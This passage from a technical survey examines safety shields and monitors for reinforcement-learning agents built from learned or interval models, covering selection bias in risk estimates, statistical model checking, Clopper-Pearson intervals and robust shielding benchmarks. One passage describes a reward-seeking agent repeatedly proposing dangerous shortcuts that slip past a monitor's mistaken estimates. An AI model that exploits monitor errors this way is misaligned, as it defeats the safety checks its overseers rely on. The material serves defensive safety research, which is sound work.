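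With a risk threshold of 5%, a monitor with an exact model would block all 20 actions. A monitor with the learned model passes every action that caused harm at most once in its trials, which is about eight actions on average. Their predicted risk averages 3.4%, but their real risk is 10%. The estimates for all 20 actions are correct on average, but those for the passed actions are too low because the monitor passes only actions with low estimates.

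The monitor's own risk calculation makes a similar selection, because value iteration keeps only the smallest risk at each state. If the 20 actions above are the options in some later state, the smallest estimated risk is zero 92.5% of the time, and the calculation passes this zero back to every earlier state from which the agent can reach that one. The monitor then wrongly treats the later state as having a safe way out and lets the agent approach it.

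A reward-seeking agent can make matters worse. If dangerous shortcuts earn high reward, the agent may propose them repeatedly, and the monitor will let through the ones it wrongly judges safe. Goodall and Belardinelli note in *RECREG* that when a shield wrongly allows unsafe actions early in training, the agent may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high reward. They train the agent to treat any action the shield rejects as having no value, but this can help only once the shield's estimates have improved enough to reject the unsafe actions.

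*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that an agent that chooses the candidate action a model rates best loses at most twice the largest error in any candidate's rating. It loses nothing if the best candidate's true lead over the next one is more than twice that error. The paper also counts the error in evaluating a predicted state, which the simulation lemma leaves out. A monitor that classifies an unsafe state as safe adds this error to $He$.

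The lemma still holds under selection, because $e$ is the largest error over all states and actions and therefore covers whichever action the monitor passes. Its guarantee can fail if a designer replaces $e$ with the error of a typical action. In the example, an estimate typically differs from the true risk by about 7 percentage points, but the estimate for an action that looks perfectly safe is off by 10.

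### Errors that cancel or do not matter

The lemma describes the worst case, and many model errors have no effect on risk at all. An exact version of the lemma shows which ones matter. Jamieson gives it for discounted reward in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning. For a violation probability over $H$ steps under a fixed policy, it becomes

$$R_H(s_0) - \hat{R}_H(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[ \sum_{s'} \big( P(s' \mid s_t,a_t) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s_t,a_t) \big)\, R_{H-t-1}(s') \right].$$

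$R_k(s)$ is the real risk from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, $\hat{R}_k(s)$ is the model's estimate of that risk, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average over runs of the model. At each step, the formula multiplies the error in each next state's probability by that state's real risk. Moving probability between two equally dangerous states therefore adds no error to the predicted risk.

Suppose the walkway has a left and a right lane that are equally safe, and compare two models. The first omits the fall but is otherwise correct, so its one-step error is 0.001 and it predicts zero risk. The second has the correct fall probability but is off by 0.2 in the probability that the robot drifts into the left lane rather than the right. Its one-step error is 200 times as large, but it predicts the 100-step risk exactly.

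Errors can also cancel. Suppose a model puts the fall probability per step at 0.0005 on the first half of the walkway and 0.0015 on the second half, when the true probability is 0.001 throughout. For a patrol that spends 50 steps on each half, the model predicts a risk of 9.5%, which is correct. But if the robot can also spend all 100 steps on one half, the model predicts 4.9% for the first half and 13.9% for the second. A monitor with a 5% threshold then passes only the patrol on the first half, where the errors no longer cancel and the true risk is still 9.5%.

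Errors in states that the agent cannot reach within the horizon make no difference either. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the model may need to be accurate only in the states relevant to safety. This would help, because accuracy in every state may require exploring the entire environment (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024). However, a designer has to identify the relevant states, and a model with a missing transition can make a dangerous state look irrelevant.

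### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Developers commonly test a model by its average error on recorded data. The most common situations count most toward that average, and few of them are dangerous if the recorded behavior was careful.

On the greasy warehouse floor, a robot in lane 1 slides off the edge with probability 0.1 at each step. Suppose a cautious driver recorded 10,000 steps, only ten of them in lane 1, and never slid in those ten, which has a probability of 35%. A model that gives lane 1 a slide probability of zero but is correct everywhere else has an average error of 0.0001 on this data. An agent that drives along lane 1 for ten steps falls with a probability of 65%, but the model predicts zero. This error of 0.65 is far larger than the maximum of 0.001 suggested by multiplying the average error by the ten steps.

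*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents a version of the lemma that uses average error. This version requires an additional term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the policy that collected the data. The term can be large for a monitor, because a monitor's main purpose is to judge actions that a careful operator would not have taken.

A small error in distance can also cause a large error in predicted risk. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives the example of a robot crossing terrain with cliffs. At the very edge of a cliff, the robot may still have a good chance of reaching its goal, but after a small step to the side it has none. A model that predicts the robot's position to within two centimeters would do well in most tests, but near the cliff a difference of two centimeters could determine whether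 the robot falls.

A more useful test is to take only the actions the monitor passes and compare how often they cause harm with the risk the model predicted for them. Of the 20 actions above, the ones that passed would cause harm in about 10% of new trials, compared with the 3.4% the model predicted.

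## How much data does it take to certify a learned model?

A designer can use the safety margin $He$ only if they know the one-step error $e$, and calculating $e$ requires the true probabilities. Data can still give a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Statistical model checking produces such bounds by estimating from samples the probability that a system meets a formal requirement.

The term covers two procedures. The first runs a simulator many times and counts the runs that end in harm. The second estimates each transition probability from recorded data and then calculates the risk. A designer can use only the second to judge how far to trust the model.

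### Counting simulated runs

A simulated run of $H$ steps either breaks the safety requirement or keeps it, so a batch of runs behaves like a series of coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of runs that end in harm is within $\varepsilon$ of the simulator's own violation probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, if the number of runs $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

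For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) show in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that a sharper method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, needs at most 9,701. Neither number depends on how many states the system has, which makes the procedure attractive for large systems. But each policy needs its own batch of runs.

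If the simulator is itself a learned model, its errors come on top of the sampling error. Goodall and Belardinelli deal with both in their 2024 paper on continuous environments. Their monitor simulates the agent's policy forward from the current state at every step, and the backup policy takes over if too many of the simulated runs end in harm. Their theorem puts the estimated risk within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, under two conditions:

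$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2H^2} \ \text{ in every state.}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real next-state distribution $P$ and the learned one $\hat{P}$ when the agent follows its policy. For a finite set of states it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \ln \frac{P(s')}{\hat{P}(s')},$$

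which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows quickly when the model gives too little probability to something that really happens.

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the first condition requires about 2,950 runs, while sampling the true system would take 738. The first condition needs four times as many because the theorem allows only half of $\varepsilon$ for sampling error, leaving the other half for the model's error, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the runs. By Pinsker's inequality, the second condition limits the model's one-step error to $\varepsilon/(2H)$, so over $H$ steps these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$.

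The monitor then has to subtract the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from its risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, it accepts an action only if at most 5% of the simulated runs end in harm. A threshold of 0.01 needs a tolerance below 0.01, and therefore more than 73,000 runs for every decision. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the tolerance, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. The 5% chance of error applies to each check separately, so a designer who wants 95% confidence that 1,000 checks are all correct has to lower $\delta$ to 0.00005, which raises the number of runs per check from about 2,950 to about 8,500.

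More simulated runs cannot make up for a bad model. If the model of the walkway omits the fall, a million simulated runs will contain no falls, and the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk in the model is below four in a million. The real risk over 100 steps is 9.5%. This does not contradict the theorem, because a model with a missing transition fails the second condition.

A model that includes the fall can easily fail the condition too. For 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, the divergence must stay below $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. If the true fall probability is 0.001, the learned probability must be within about 0.000016 of it. The simulation lemma alone would permit an error of 0.00025, so the divergence is a strict measure for rare events. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong". They note that earlier work establishes how much data is enough to meet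 it with high probability for some families of continuous systems. For other systems, the designer needs a way to bound the model's error from data.

### Learning every transition

The second procedure provides such a bound for systems with finitely many states. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the standard version:

1. For each state and action, count how often the data contain that pair ($n$) and how often each next state followed ($k$).
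2. Divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally among the transitions, so that each gets $\delta_T = \delta / N$ if there are $N$ of them.
3. Calculate an interval for each transition probability that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta_T$.
4. Find the highest and lowest risk that any model within all these intervals could have.

The second step uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 transitions, each interval is wrong with probability at most 0.00005, so all 1,000 are correct with probability at least 95%. This type of guarantee is called PAC ("probably approximately correct").

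For the third step, most earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality again, which gives the interval

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Its width depends only on the number of samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval also uses the observed frequency. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer occurrences in $n$ samples has probability exactly $\delta_T/2$, and its lower end is the value at which seeing $k$ or more has that probability. Written with quantiles of the beta distribution, the interval is

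$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta_T}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right),\ B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta_T}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right)\right],$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a Beta$(a,b)$ variable falls with probability $q$. If the outcome never occurred, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to $1-(\delta_T/2)^{1/n}$.

### Ten thousand steps without a fall

Suppose the walkway belongs to a model with 1,000 transitions, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the robot has taken 10,000 recorded steps there without falling. Hoeffding's inequality puts the fall probability per step below about 0.023, and Clopper-Pearson puts it below about 0.0011. Over 100 steps, the worst-case risk of falling is 90% with Hoeffding's inequality and 10% with Clopper-Pearson.

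| Steps without a fall | Upper bound per step, Hoeffding | Upper bound per step, Clopper-Pearson | Worst 100-step risk, Hoeffding | Worst 100-step risk, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0011 | 90% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.0073 | 0.00011 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0023 | 0.000011 | 21% | 0.1% |

With ten times as much data, the Clopper-Pearson bound is ten times smaller, but the Hoeffding bound is only about three times smaller. To certify a 100-step risk of 1%, a designer would need about 105,000 steps without a fall using Clopper-Pearson and about 525 million using Hoeffding.

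The gap is this large only for rare events. Meggendorfer and colleagues compare the methods on the hardest case, an outcome that occurs half the time, and find that Clopper-Pearson reduces the data needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. Accidents are usually rare, so the choice of interval matters far more for a safety monitor than that comparison suggests.

The bound is still 10% after 10,000 steps without a fall because a true fall probability of 0.001 cannot be ruled out. With that probability, a record this clean would occur about once in 22,000 attempts. To be confident in 1,000 intervals at once, the designer can rule out a fall probability only if it would produce such a record less than once in 40,000 attempts. The number of transitions has a modest effect on each interval: the same record would give a worst-case risk of 3.6% with a single transition to estimate and 16% with a million.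 The amount of data grows mainly because every state-action pair needs its own samples. If the 1,000 transitions come from 500 pairs with two outcomes each, 10,000 samples of each pair add up to five million.

Some popular confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, has zero width when the data contain no falls. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. Five of eight tools used a method that provably achieves its stated confidence when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixes the precision.

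Meggendorfer and colleagues originally recommended either the Clopper-Pearson interval or a corrected version of the Wilson score interval. The later survey, which the same three researchers co-wrote, warns that the corrected Wilson interval can fall short of its stated confidence when that confidence is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Both conditions apply to a designer who splits $\delta$ over many transitions and is looking for rare accidents.

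### From intervals to a range of risks

An MDP in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds is an interval MDP. Solving it takes a small change to value iteration. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the equation for the probability of reaching a goal. For the risk of reaching an unsafe state, it becomes

$$\overline{V}_k(s) = \min_a \ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \overline{V}_{k-1}(s'),$$

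where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution that respects the intervals and sums to 1. The agent picks the safest action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the most harmful distribution the data allow. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the best case.

The opponent's choice is easy to calculate. Each next state gets the lower end of its interval, and the remaining probability then goes to the most dangerous states first, up to the upper ends of their intervals. Suppose an action can lead to the following states.

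| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Near the edge | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Far from the edge | 0.01 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The lower ends of the intervals add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 of the probability to assign. In the worst case, 0.02 goes to the accident, 0.10 to the state near the edge and 0.03 to the state far from it. The risk of the action is then 0.0433, compared with 0.0145 in the best case. If all the intervals are correct, the true risk is between these two values.

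This range holds for every policy, horizon and threshold at once, so the designer can change any of them without collecting new data. The policy with the smallest worst-case risk can also serve as the backup policy, and its real risk is no higher than the calculated worst case if the intervals are correct.

The guarantee also holds despite the selection effect in the earlier example of 20 actions, each with a true risk of 10% and 20 trials. If the designer splits a $\delta$ of 0.05 among them, even an action with no harm in its trials gets an upper bound of 28%, so a monitor with a 5% threshold blocks all 20. To pass, an action would need 131 trials without harm, and the chance of that with a true risk of 10% is about one in a million.

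This protection prevents some useful work. An action with a true risk of 1% has only a 27% chance of getting through 131 trials without harm. In the other 73% of cases, the monitor blocks an acceptable action until the designer collects more data.

### When nobody knows which outcomes are possible

In the walkway calculation, the data put a lower bound on the probability of staying on, and the rest counted as a fall, so the designer did not need to know beforehand that the robot could fall. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) handle unobserved outcomes the same way in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. They take the lower end of the interval for each next state in the data, then assign the remaining probability to the worst possible outcome for one bound and the best possible outcome for the other. Over a fixed horizon, this gives valid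 bounds without knowing the transition graph.

Over an unlimited horizon, the worst case is useless because a small remainder at every step eventually adds up to certain harm. To get a bound below 1, the designer has to establish at some point that the robot can stay on the walkway forever. The designer can do this with a known transition graph, or just by knowing how many next states each action has and sampling until all of them have appeared.

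Without that knowledge, data alone cannot settle it, because any finite test could miss a rare enough fall. Methods for unknown graphs therefore assume a minimum transition probability, $p_{\min}$: anything that can happen at all happens with at least this probability. The chance of missing such an outcome in $n$ samples is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, and this falls below $\delta_T$ once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta_T}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

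With the $\delta_T$ of 0.00005 used above, the designer needs 9,899 samples of each state-action pair for a $p_{\min}$ of 0.001, and about 9.9 million for a $p_{\min}$ of one in a million. Ashok and colleagues also use $p_{\min}$ to split $\delta$, since an action can have at most $1/p_{\min}$ next states.

They consider the assumption light in many realistic settings. For example, chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and for a system described in a modeling language, the designer can read the smallest probability from the code. No such bound is known for a greasy floor. If the designer assumes 0.001 but the true fall probability is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that none of the 9,899 samples includes a fall. The designer would then wrongly declare the walkway completely safe with 99.995% confidence.

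### From impossible to practical numbers

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first guarantees of this kind for MDPs over an unlimited horizon. When the transition probabilities are unknown, its method updates a risk estimate directly from samples instead of building a model of the transitions, but collecting enough samples for an update takes too long to be practical. Ashok and colleagues calculate that on a benchmark with 272 states, the first update would come after about $10^{338}$ steps.

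Learning the transitions made the problem manageable. In a toy example where the older method needs more than a billion steps before it changes anything, Ashok and colleagues obtain a first, rough improvement from five samples and an interval of width 0.1 from 500. They also ran their algorithm on 16 benchmarks for 30 minutes each, with and without information about the transition graph. With the graph information, the final interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16. Without it, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on only six, and the algorithm learned nothing on five. On a model of a wireless network, the algorithm found the exact answer with the graph information but ended with an interval of width 0.87 without it.

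Some of this advantage comes from risks that can be determined from the graph alone. If no path leads from a state to harm, the risk there is zero whatever the probabilities are. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this idea by allocating $\delta$ only to transitions that can affect the requirement. They leave out states whose risk the graph already determines. They also leave out the internal transitions of any region in which the agent can always get from each state to every other, because all states in such a region have the same value. Where a state can be reached only through one other state, they estimate the two steps as one.

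Together with the better intervals, these changes reduced the data needed to match the older method by a factor of 2 to 134 on nine benchmarks. In the best case, the improved method needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. To estimate the probability of a crash in a version of Pac-Man, it needed 99 instead of 1,560. However, the older method's risk estimates were sometimes too imprecise for a monitor to use, so matching them means little. On one network benchmark, the older method used 2.5 million samples to produce an interval of width 0.91, and the improved method needed 179,000 to match it.

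All these counts apply only if someone can collect samples wherever they are needed, including next to the hazard. Collecting 10,000 samples in lane 1 of the warehouse would involve about 1,000 falls, which is acceptable only in a simulator or a padded test hall.

### Sharing data between transitions

Estimating every transition probability separately ignores what the designer knows about how the transitions are related. For example, ten machines that are each either working or broken have 1,024 possible joint states and more than a million transition probabilities per action. But if the chance that a machine works at the next step depends only on its own condition and that of one neighbor, there are only 40 probabilities to learn per action. Each observed step also provides a sample for all ten machines.

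In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) build intervals for such separate components. These intervals are hard to combine. Suppose one machine works at the next step with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives a probability of up to 0.18 that both work and up to 0.24 that only the second does. These two maximums cannot occur together, because the first requires probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the chance that only the second machine works is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. An analysis that lets an opponent choose both values therefore assumes more harm than any real system could cause.

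Schnitzer and colleagues add linear constraints that rule out many of these impossible combinations. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, their method needed 60,000 simulated flights to reach the same guarantee that ordinary interval learning reached with a million. Simply multiplying the ends of the intervals needed 100,000 flights to reach it.

Their 2026 paper on parameter learning covers systems in which many transition probabilities depend on a few unknown quantities. In its main example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. An interval for the success rate at one position restricts the possible pairs of reliabilities to a strip, and the strips from different positions overlap in a small region. Data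 from one position therefore narrow the estimates at every position, including those the rover has never visited.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared methods on the same 100,000 runs of a rover benchmark with about 192,000 states. Ordinary intervals bounded the probability that the best policy meets the requirement between 0 and 0.797, even with pooled data for transitions with identical formulas. Using the shared quantities narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515.

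The savings depend on the assumed structure being correct. The method partially checks this, because the region is empty if no values of the unknown quantities fit all the intervals. When the structure is correct, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is evidence against the structure.

However, the check cannot detect an error inside a pool. Suppose a designer assumes that the fall probability is the same at 500 places and pools 10,000 steps from each. The data contain ten falls, all at a single icy spot where the true fall probability is 0.001 per step. The pooled upper bound is about 0.0000037 per step, so the worst-case risk over 100 steps is calculated as 0.04%. A robot that spends those 100 steps on the icy spot has a 9.5% chance of falling. Since all 500 places share one interval, the check has no second interval to compare it with. Separate counts would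 have shown ten falls at one place and none at the other 499.

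## What does a shield built from past data guarantee?

Once a designer has an interval for every transition probability, they can compute a shield from the intervals and keep it fixed while the agent trains and works. If the intervals are correct, the shield can keep the total probability of harm below a limit, whatever the agent tries to do. But it blocks more actions than a shield computed from an exact model would. With too little data, no shield can meet the limit.

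### Budgets for the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, extends the violation budgets they introduced a year earlier for exact models. The agent still starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of harm and divides it among the possible next states. But when the model gives only intervals for the probabilities, the expected next budget depends on which values are true, so the new shield uses the values that make the expected budget largest.

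The method first needs an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the risk that remains in each state if the agent acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are as bad as the data allow. The bound must be 1 in every unsafe state, and everywhere else it must satisfy

$$\beta(s) \ \ge\ \min_a \ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s').$$

The right-hand side applies one round of value iteration, also called the robust Bellman operator, to the interval MDP. Any function that satisfies the inequality is at least as large as the worst-case risk over an unlimited horizon, so it may be too cautious.

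An agent in state $s$ with budget $y$ may take action $a$ and assign a budget $b(s')$ to each next state if

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, b(s') \le y, \qquad b(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the average of the left-hand side over those actions must not exceed $y$.

In the earlier four-step example, the agent can take a shortcut at each step with a 0.1 probability of crashing. The limit here is 0.2. If the designer tests the shortcut 100 times and sees only five crashes, the point estimate is 0.05, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.016 to 0.113. Five or fewer crashes would occur in about 6% of such tests. The shields behave as follows for agents that do not choose at random.

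| Model behind the budget | Assumed crash probability | Shortcuts allowed | Real total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Point estimate | 0.05 | 4 | 0.344 |
| Interval | up to 0.113 | 1 | 0.10 |

With the interval, the first shortcut leaves a budget of 0.098, which is too small for a second shortcut at 0.113. The agent could still take the second shortcut with probability 0.87, since 0.87 × 0.113 is about 0.098. The real total risk would then be 0.178, which is within the limit.

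### Why the guarantee holds in the real environment

If the intervals contain the real probabilities, the real environment is one of the choices open to the imaginary opponent who sets the probabilities. The real expected budget after an action is therefore at most the worst-case one, which the rule keeps at or below the current budget. The rest of the proof is the same as for an exact model and shows that the probability of harm cannot exceed the starting budget. The agent also always has a permitted action, because the inequality for $\beta$ ensures that at least one action fits any budget of $\beta(s)$ or more.

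The guarantee applies from the first training step and covers every agent that follows the budget rule, including one that is untrained or pursues reward without regard for safety. The shield needs intervals only for the part of the environment that affects safety. In the Pacman task that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, up to 28 cells can hold a coin, which gives about 268 million coin patterns. The shield leaves out the coins and works with 4,624 combinations of positions and directions.

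The guarantee depends on two probabilities, the limit on harm and the confidence that the intervals are all correct. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the confidence is 95%. Before collecting the data, the designer can promise only that a run will cause harm with probability at most about 0.06, because there is a 0.05 chance that the limit does not apply. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would lower this bound to about 0.011. Since the shield is fixed, a data set that produces incorrect intervals affects every later run.

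### How much reward the intervals cost

If $\beta$ is calculated exactly, the shield allows every policy that would be safe under all the probabilities in the intervals. A less strict shield would allow some policy that cannot be shown to be safe from the data. The shield may exclude the best policy for the real environment, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward can be lost this way.

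For discounted reward, the loss is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest possible difference in reward between two policies:

$$\epsilon = \frac{c}{c + p - \beta(s_0)} + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + \Delta}{\kappa + T\eta + \Delta}.$$

The first term accounts for the error from an imprecise calculation. Here $c$ is the largest gap between $\beta$ and the exact worst-case risk, $p$ is the limit on harm, and $s_0$ is the starting state. More computing time reduces this term without new data.

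The other two terms come from the way the proof constructs a safe policy. The constructed policy follows the best policy for the real environment for $T$ steps, then switches to the policy with the smallest worst-case risk. The loss from switching is at most $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it is smaller when the switch comes later. But a later switch gives model error more steps in which to accumulate. To make up for that error, the constructed policy behaves very cautiously for a whole run, with a probability equal to the last term.

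In that term, $\eta$ is the largest total variation distance between the real next-state distribution and any distribution the intervals allow. $\Delta$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the worst-case risk exceeds the real smallest risk. The safety margin $\kappa$ is the distance between the limit $p$ and the worst-case risk of the cautious policy at the start.

Suppose the limit is 0.21, the smallest real risk at the start is 0.10, and the intervals raise the worst-case risk to 0.11, so $\kappa$ is 0.10. With $\Delta = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.0001$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and an exact calculation, the best choice of $T$ is about 83, and the possible loss is 17%. If wider intervals raise the worst-case risk to 0.20, $\kappa$ shrinks to 0.01 and $\Delta$ is at least 0.10. If $\eta$ is also ten times larger, the possible loss is 96%. When the worst-case risk is close to the limit, the shield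 has almost no guarantee on reward, although its safety guarantee is unchanged.

For undiscounted reward, the bound depends on how long a run takes to reach either harm or a region where harm is impossible. The general formula for this time gives more than $10^{360}$ steps in a gridworld with 225 cells and a smallest transition probability of 0.025. The theorem still shows that the loss shrinks to zero as the data grow, but a designer cannot use it to predict how much reward will be lost with a particular data set.

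The reward results, unlike the safety guarantee, also require that the safety-relevant history determines everything else. This holds for the coins in Pacman, because the cells Pacman has visited determine which coins are left. It fails in one of the tests below, where the shield does not track a data buffer that fills and empties at random.

### Four shields compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four versions of the shield. One used the exact model, one used point estimates, and two used intervals. One of the interval shields was given the transition graph, and the other learned it using a known minimum transition probability.

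| Task | What counts as harm | States in the shield's model | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast setting more than 50 times in 100 steps | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Streaming with random danger | A randomly drifting danger level rises above 20 | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld | Entering a cell with a bomb | 225 | 0.5 |
| Gridworld with recovery | Not reaching a medic within 10 steps of a bomb and staying for one more | 4,950 | 0.01 |
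| Pacman | A ghost catches Pacman | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, but 10% of moves go wrong | 4,624 | 0.5 |

Every state-action pair was sampled between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator, and the intervals were built with an overall confidence of 0.95. In the gridworld, which has five actions, 20,000 samples per pair add up to 22.5 million.

At small and moderate sample sizes, the shield with point estimates often missed the required level of safety. When it did, it frequently earned high reward, for example in Pacman. The interval shields met the required level throughout. With little data, they were much safer than required and earned less reward. As the samples increased, their reward approached that of the shield with the exact model.

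At the smallest sample sizes, the interval shields sometimes did not exist. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit of 0.5. The designer then has to collect more data or accept a higher limit. A point estimate produces a risk figure however little data there is, so a designer who relies on one may not get this warning when the data are poorest.

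Not knowing the graph further raises the minimum amount of data needed. The designer also has to divide the permitted error among all conceivable transitions, which number 253,125 in the gridworld instead of at most 5,625. By Hoeffding's inequality, this division makes the intervals only about 14% wider.

Some of the tasks are undemanding. Four of the six permit harm in half of all runs, far more than most real applications could. In the first streaming task, harm depends only on how often the agent chooses the fast setting, so errors in the learned probabilities can have little effect.

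The safety measurements are also coarse. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and the experiments used three random seeds, so each point on a training curve is based on 45 episodes. A Pacman agent with exactly the permitted 5% chance of being caught in an episode has a 54% chance of being caught at least once in 15, which lowers its measured safety to 93.3% or less, below the required 95%. Even 45 episodes without harm are compatible with a violation probability of up to 6.4%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, confirming the 5% limit takes 59 episodes without harm, and confirming the recovery task's 1% limit takes 299.

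The summary curves average many evaluations during training, which reduces noise but mixes good and bad policies from different stages. In the tasks with a limit of 0.5, 45 episodes are enough to estimate the violation probability to within about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a large failure. The experiments are therefore good evidence that point estimates can fail badly and that intervals reduce reward. For small limits, the main support for the interval shields is the proof. Three seeds are also too few to test the 95% confidence level, since a correct method may produce bad intervals from one data set in twenty.

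### Learning from a fixed set of records

A simulator that can start in any state lets the designer collect equal amounts of data everywhere. Real records come from whoever was operating the system, and they contain little about actions that the operator avoided. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) studies this case, with an agent that learns only from a fixed data set recorded under an existing policy and cannot try anything out before deployment.

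Established methods for this setting aim for "safe policy improvement", meaning the new policy should, with high probability, be no worse than the old one, up to a small tolerance. One common method keeps the old policy's behavior for any action that appears too rarely in the data. If the old policy was dangerous, the new one can be too. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield that removes unsafe actions from both policies before the learning algorithm looks for improvements.

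Building the shield requires a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and the transition graph. The method then computes intervals from the data and, for each action, the worst-case probability that the system never reaches a target state or passes through an unsafe state first. The shield allows the action if this probability is below a threshold $\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, every action the shield allows also meets the threshold in the real environment.

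This guarantee covers each action separately, so it does not limit the total risk of a run, even when the intervals are correct. In the four-step example with a threshold of 0.2, the interval puts the risk of each shortcut at no more than 0.113, so the shield allows all four shortcuts, as it would with an exact model. Galesloot and colleagues leave past risk out of the calculation to keep it tractable.

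The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. When a state has none, the implementation allows the action closest to the threshold and any others of nearly equal risk. The guarantee does not cover these actions. This matters most where data are scarce, because the intervals there are wide and make every action look dangerous.

The gap can be large, as in the version of Pacman used here, which has two ghosts, 117,649 states, four actions and a threshold of 0.01. Even with a single transition per state-action pair and $\delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 80,000 visits to one pair to reduce the margin of error to 0.01. Few pairs in a realistic data set would have that many, so the fallback rule probably made many of the decisions.

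The intervals also have a smaller flaw. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the frequency observed in the data, but Galesloot and colleagues center the intervals on an estimate that their prior pulls toward equal probabilities. If an action has four possible outcomes and the same one occurs all 20 times, its estimated probability is only 0.67 under their settings for randomly generated MDPs. With so few samples, the inequality does not strictly guarantee the stated confidence.

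The experiments test the effect of unlucky data much more thoroughly. For each data set size, Galesloot and colleagues repeated everything 1,000 times, from recording new data to evaluating the learned policy, and reported the average reward over all runs and over the ten worst. Besides Pacman, the benchmarks were randomly generated MDPs with traps, a boat near a waterfall and a frozen lake with holes, all with a threshold of 0.2.

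With little data, the shielded methods generally performed better than their unshielded versions, and the advantage was usually larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the ten worst shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two performed about equally well, so in these tasks the shield did not prevent the agent from finding a good policy.

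On the frozen lake with small data sets, neither the shielded nor the unshielded policies reached the goal, but only the unshielded ones entered the holes. The shielded policies are harmless but still violate the formal requirement, which includes reaching the goal. The shield allows this because it only checks that the agent could still reach the goal after each action, and an agent can pass that check forever without reaching the goal.

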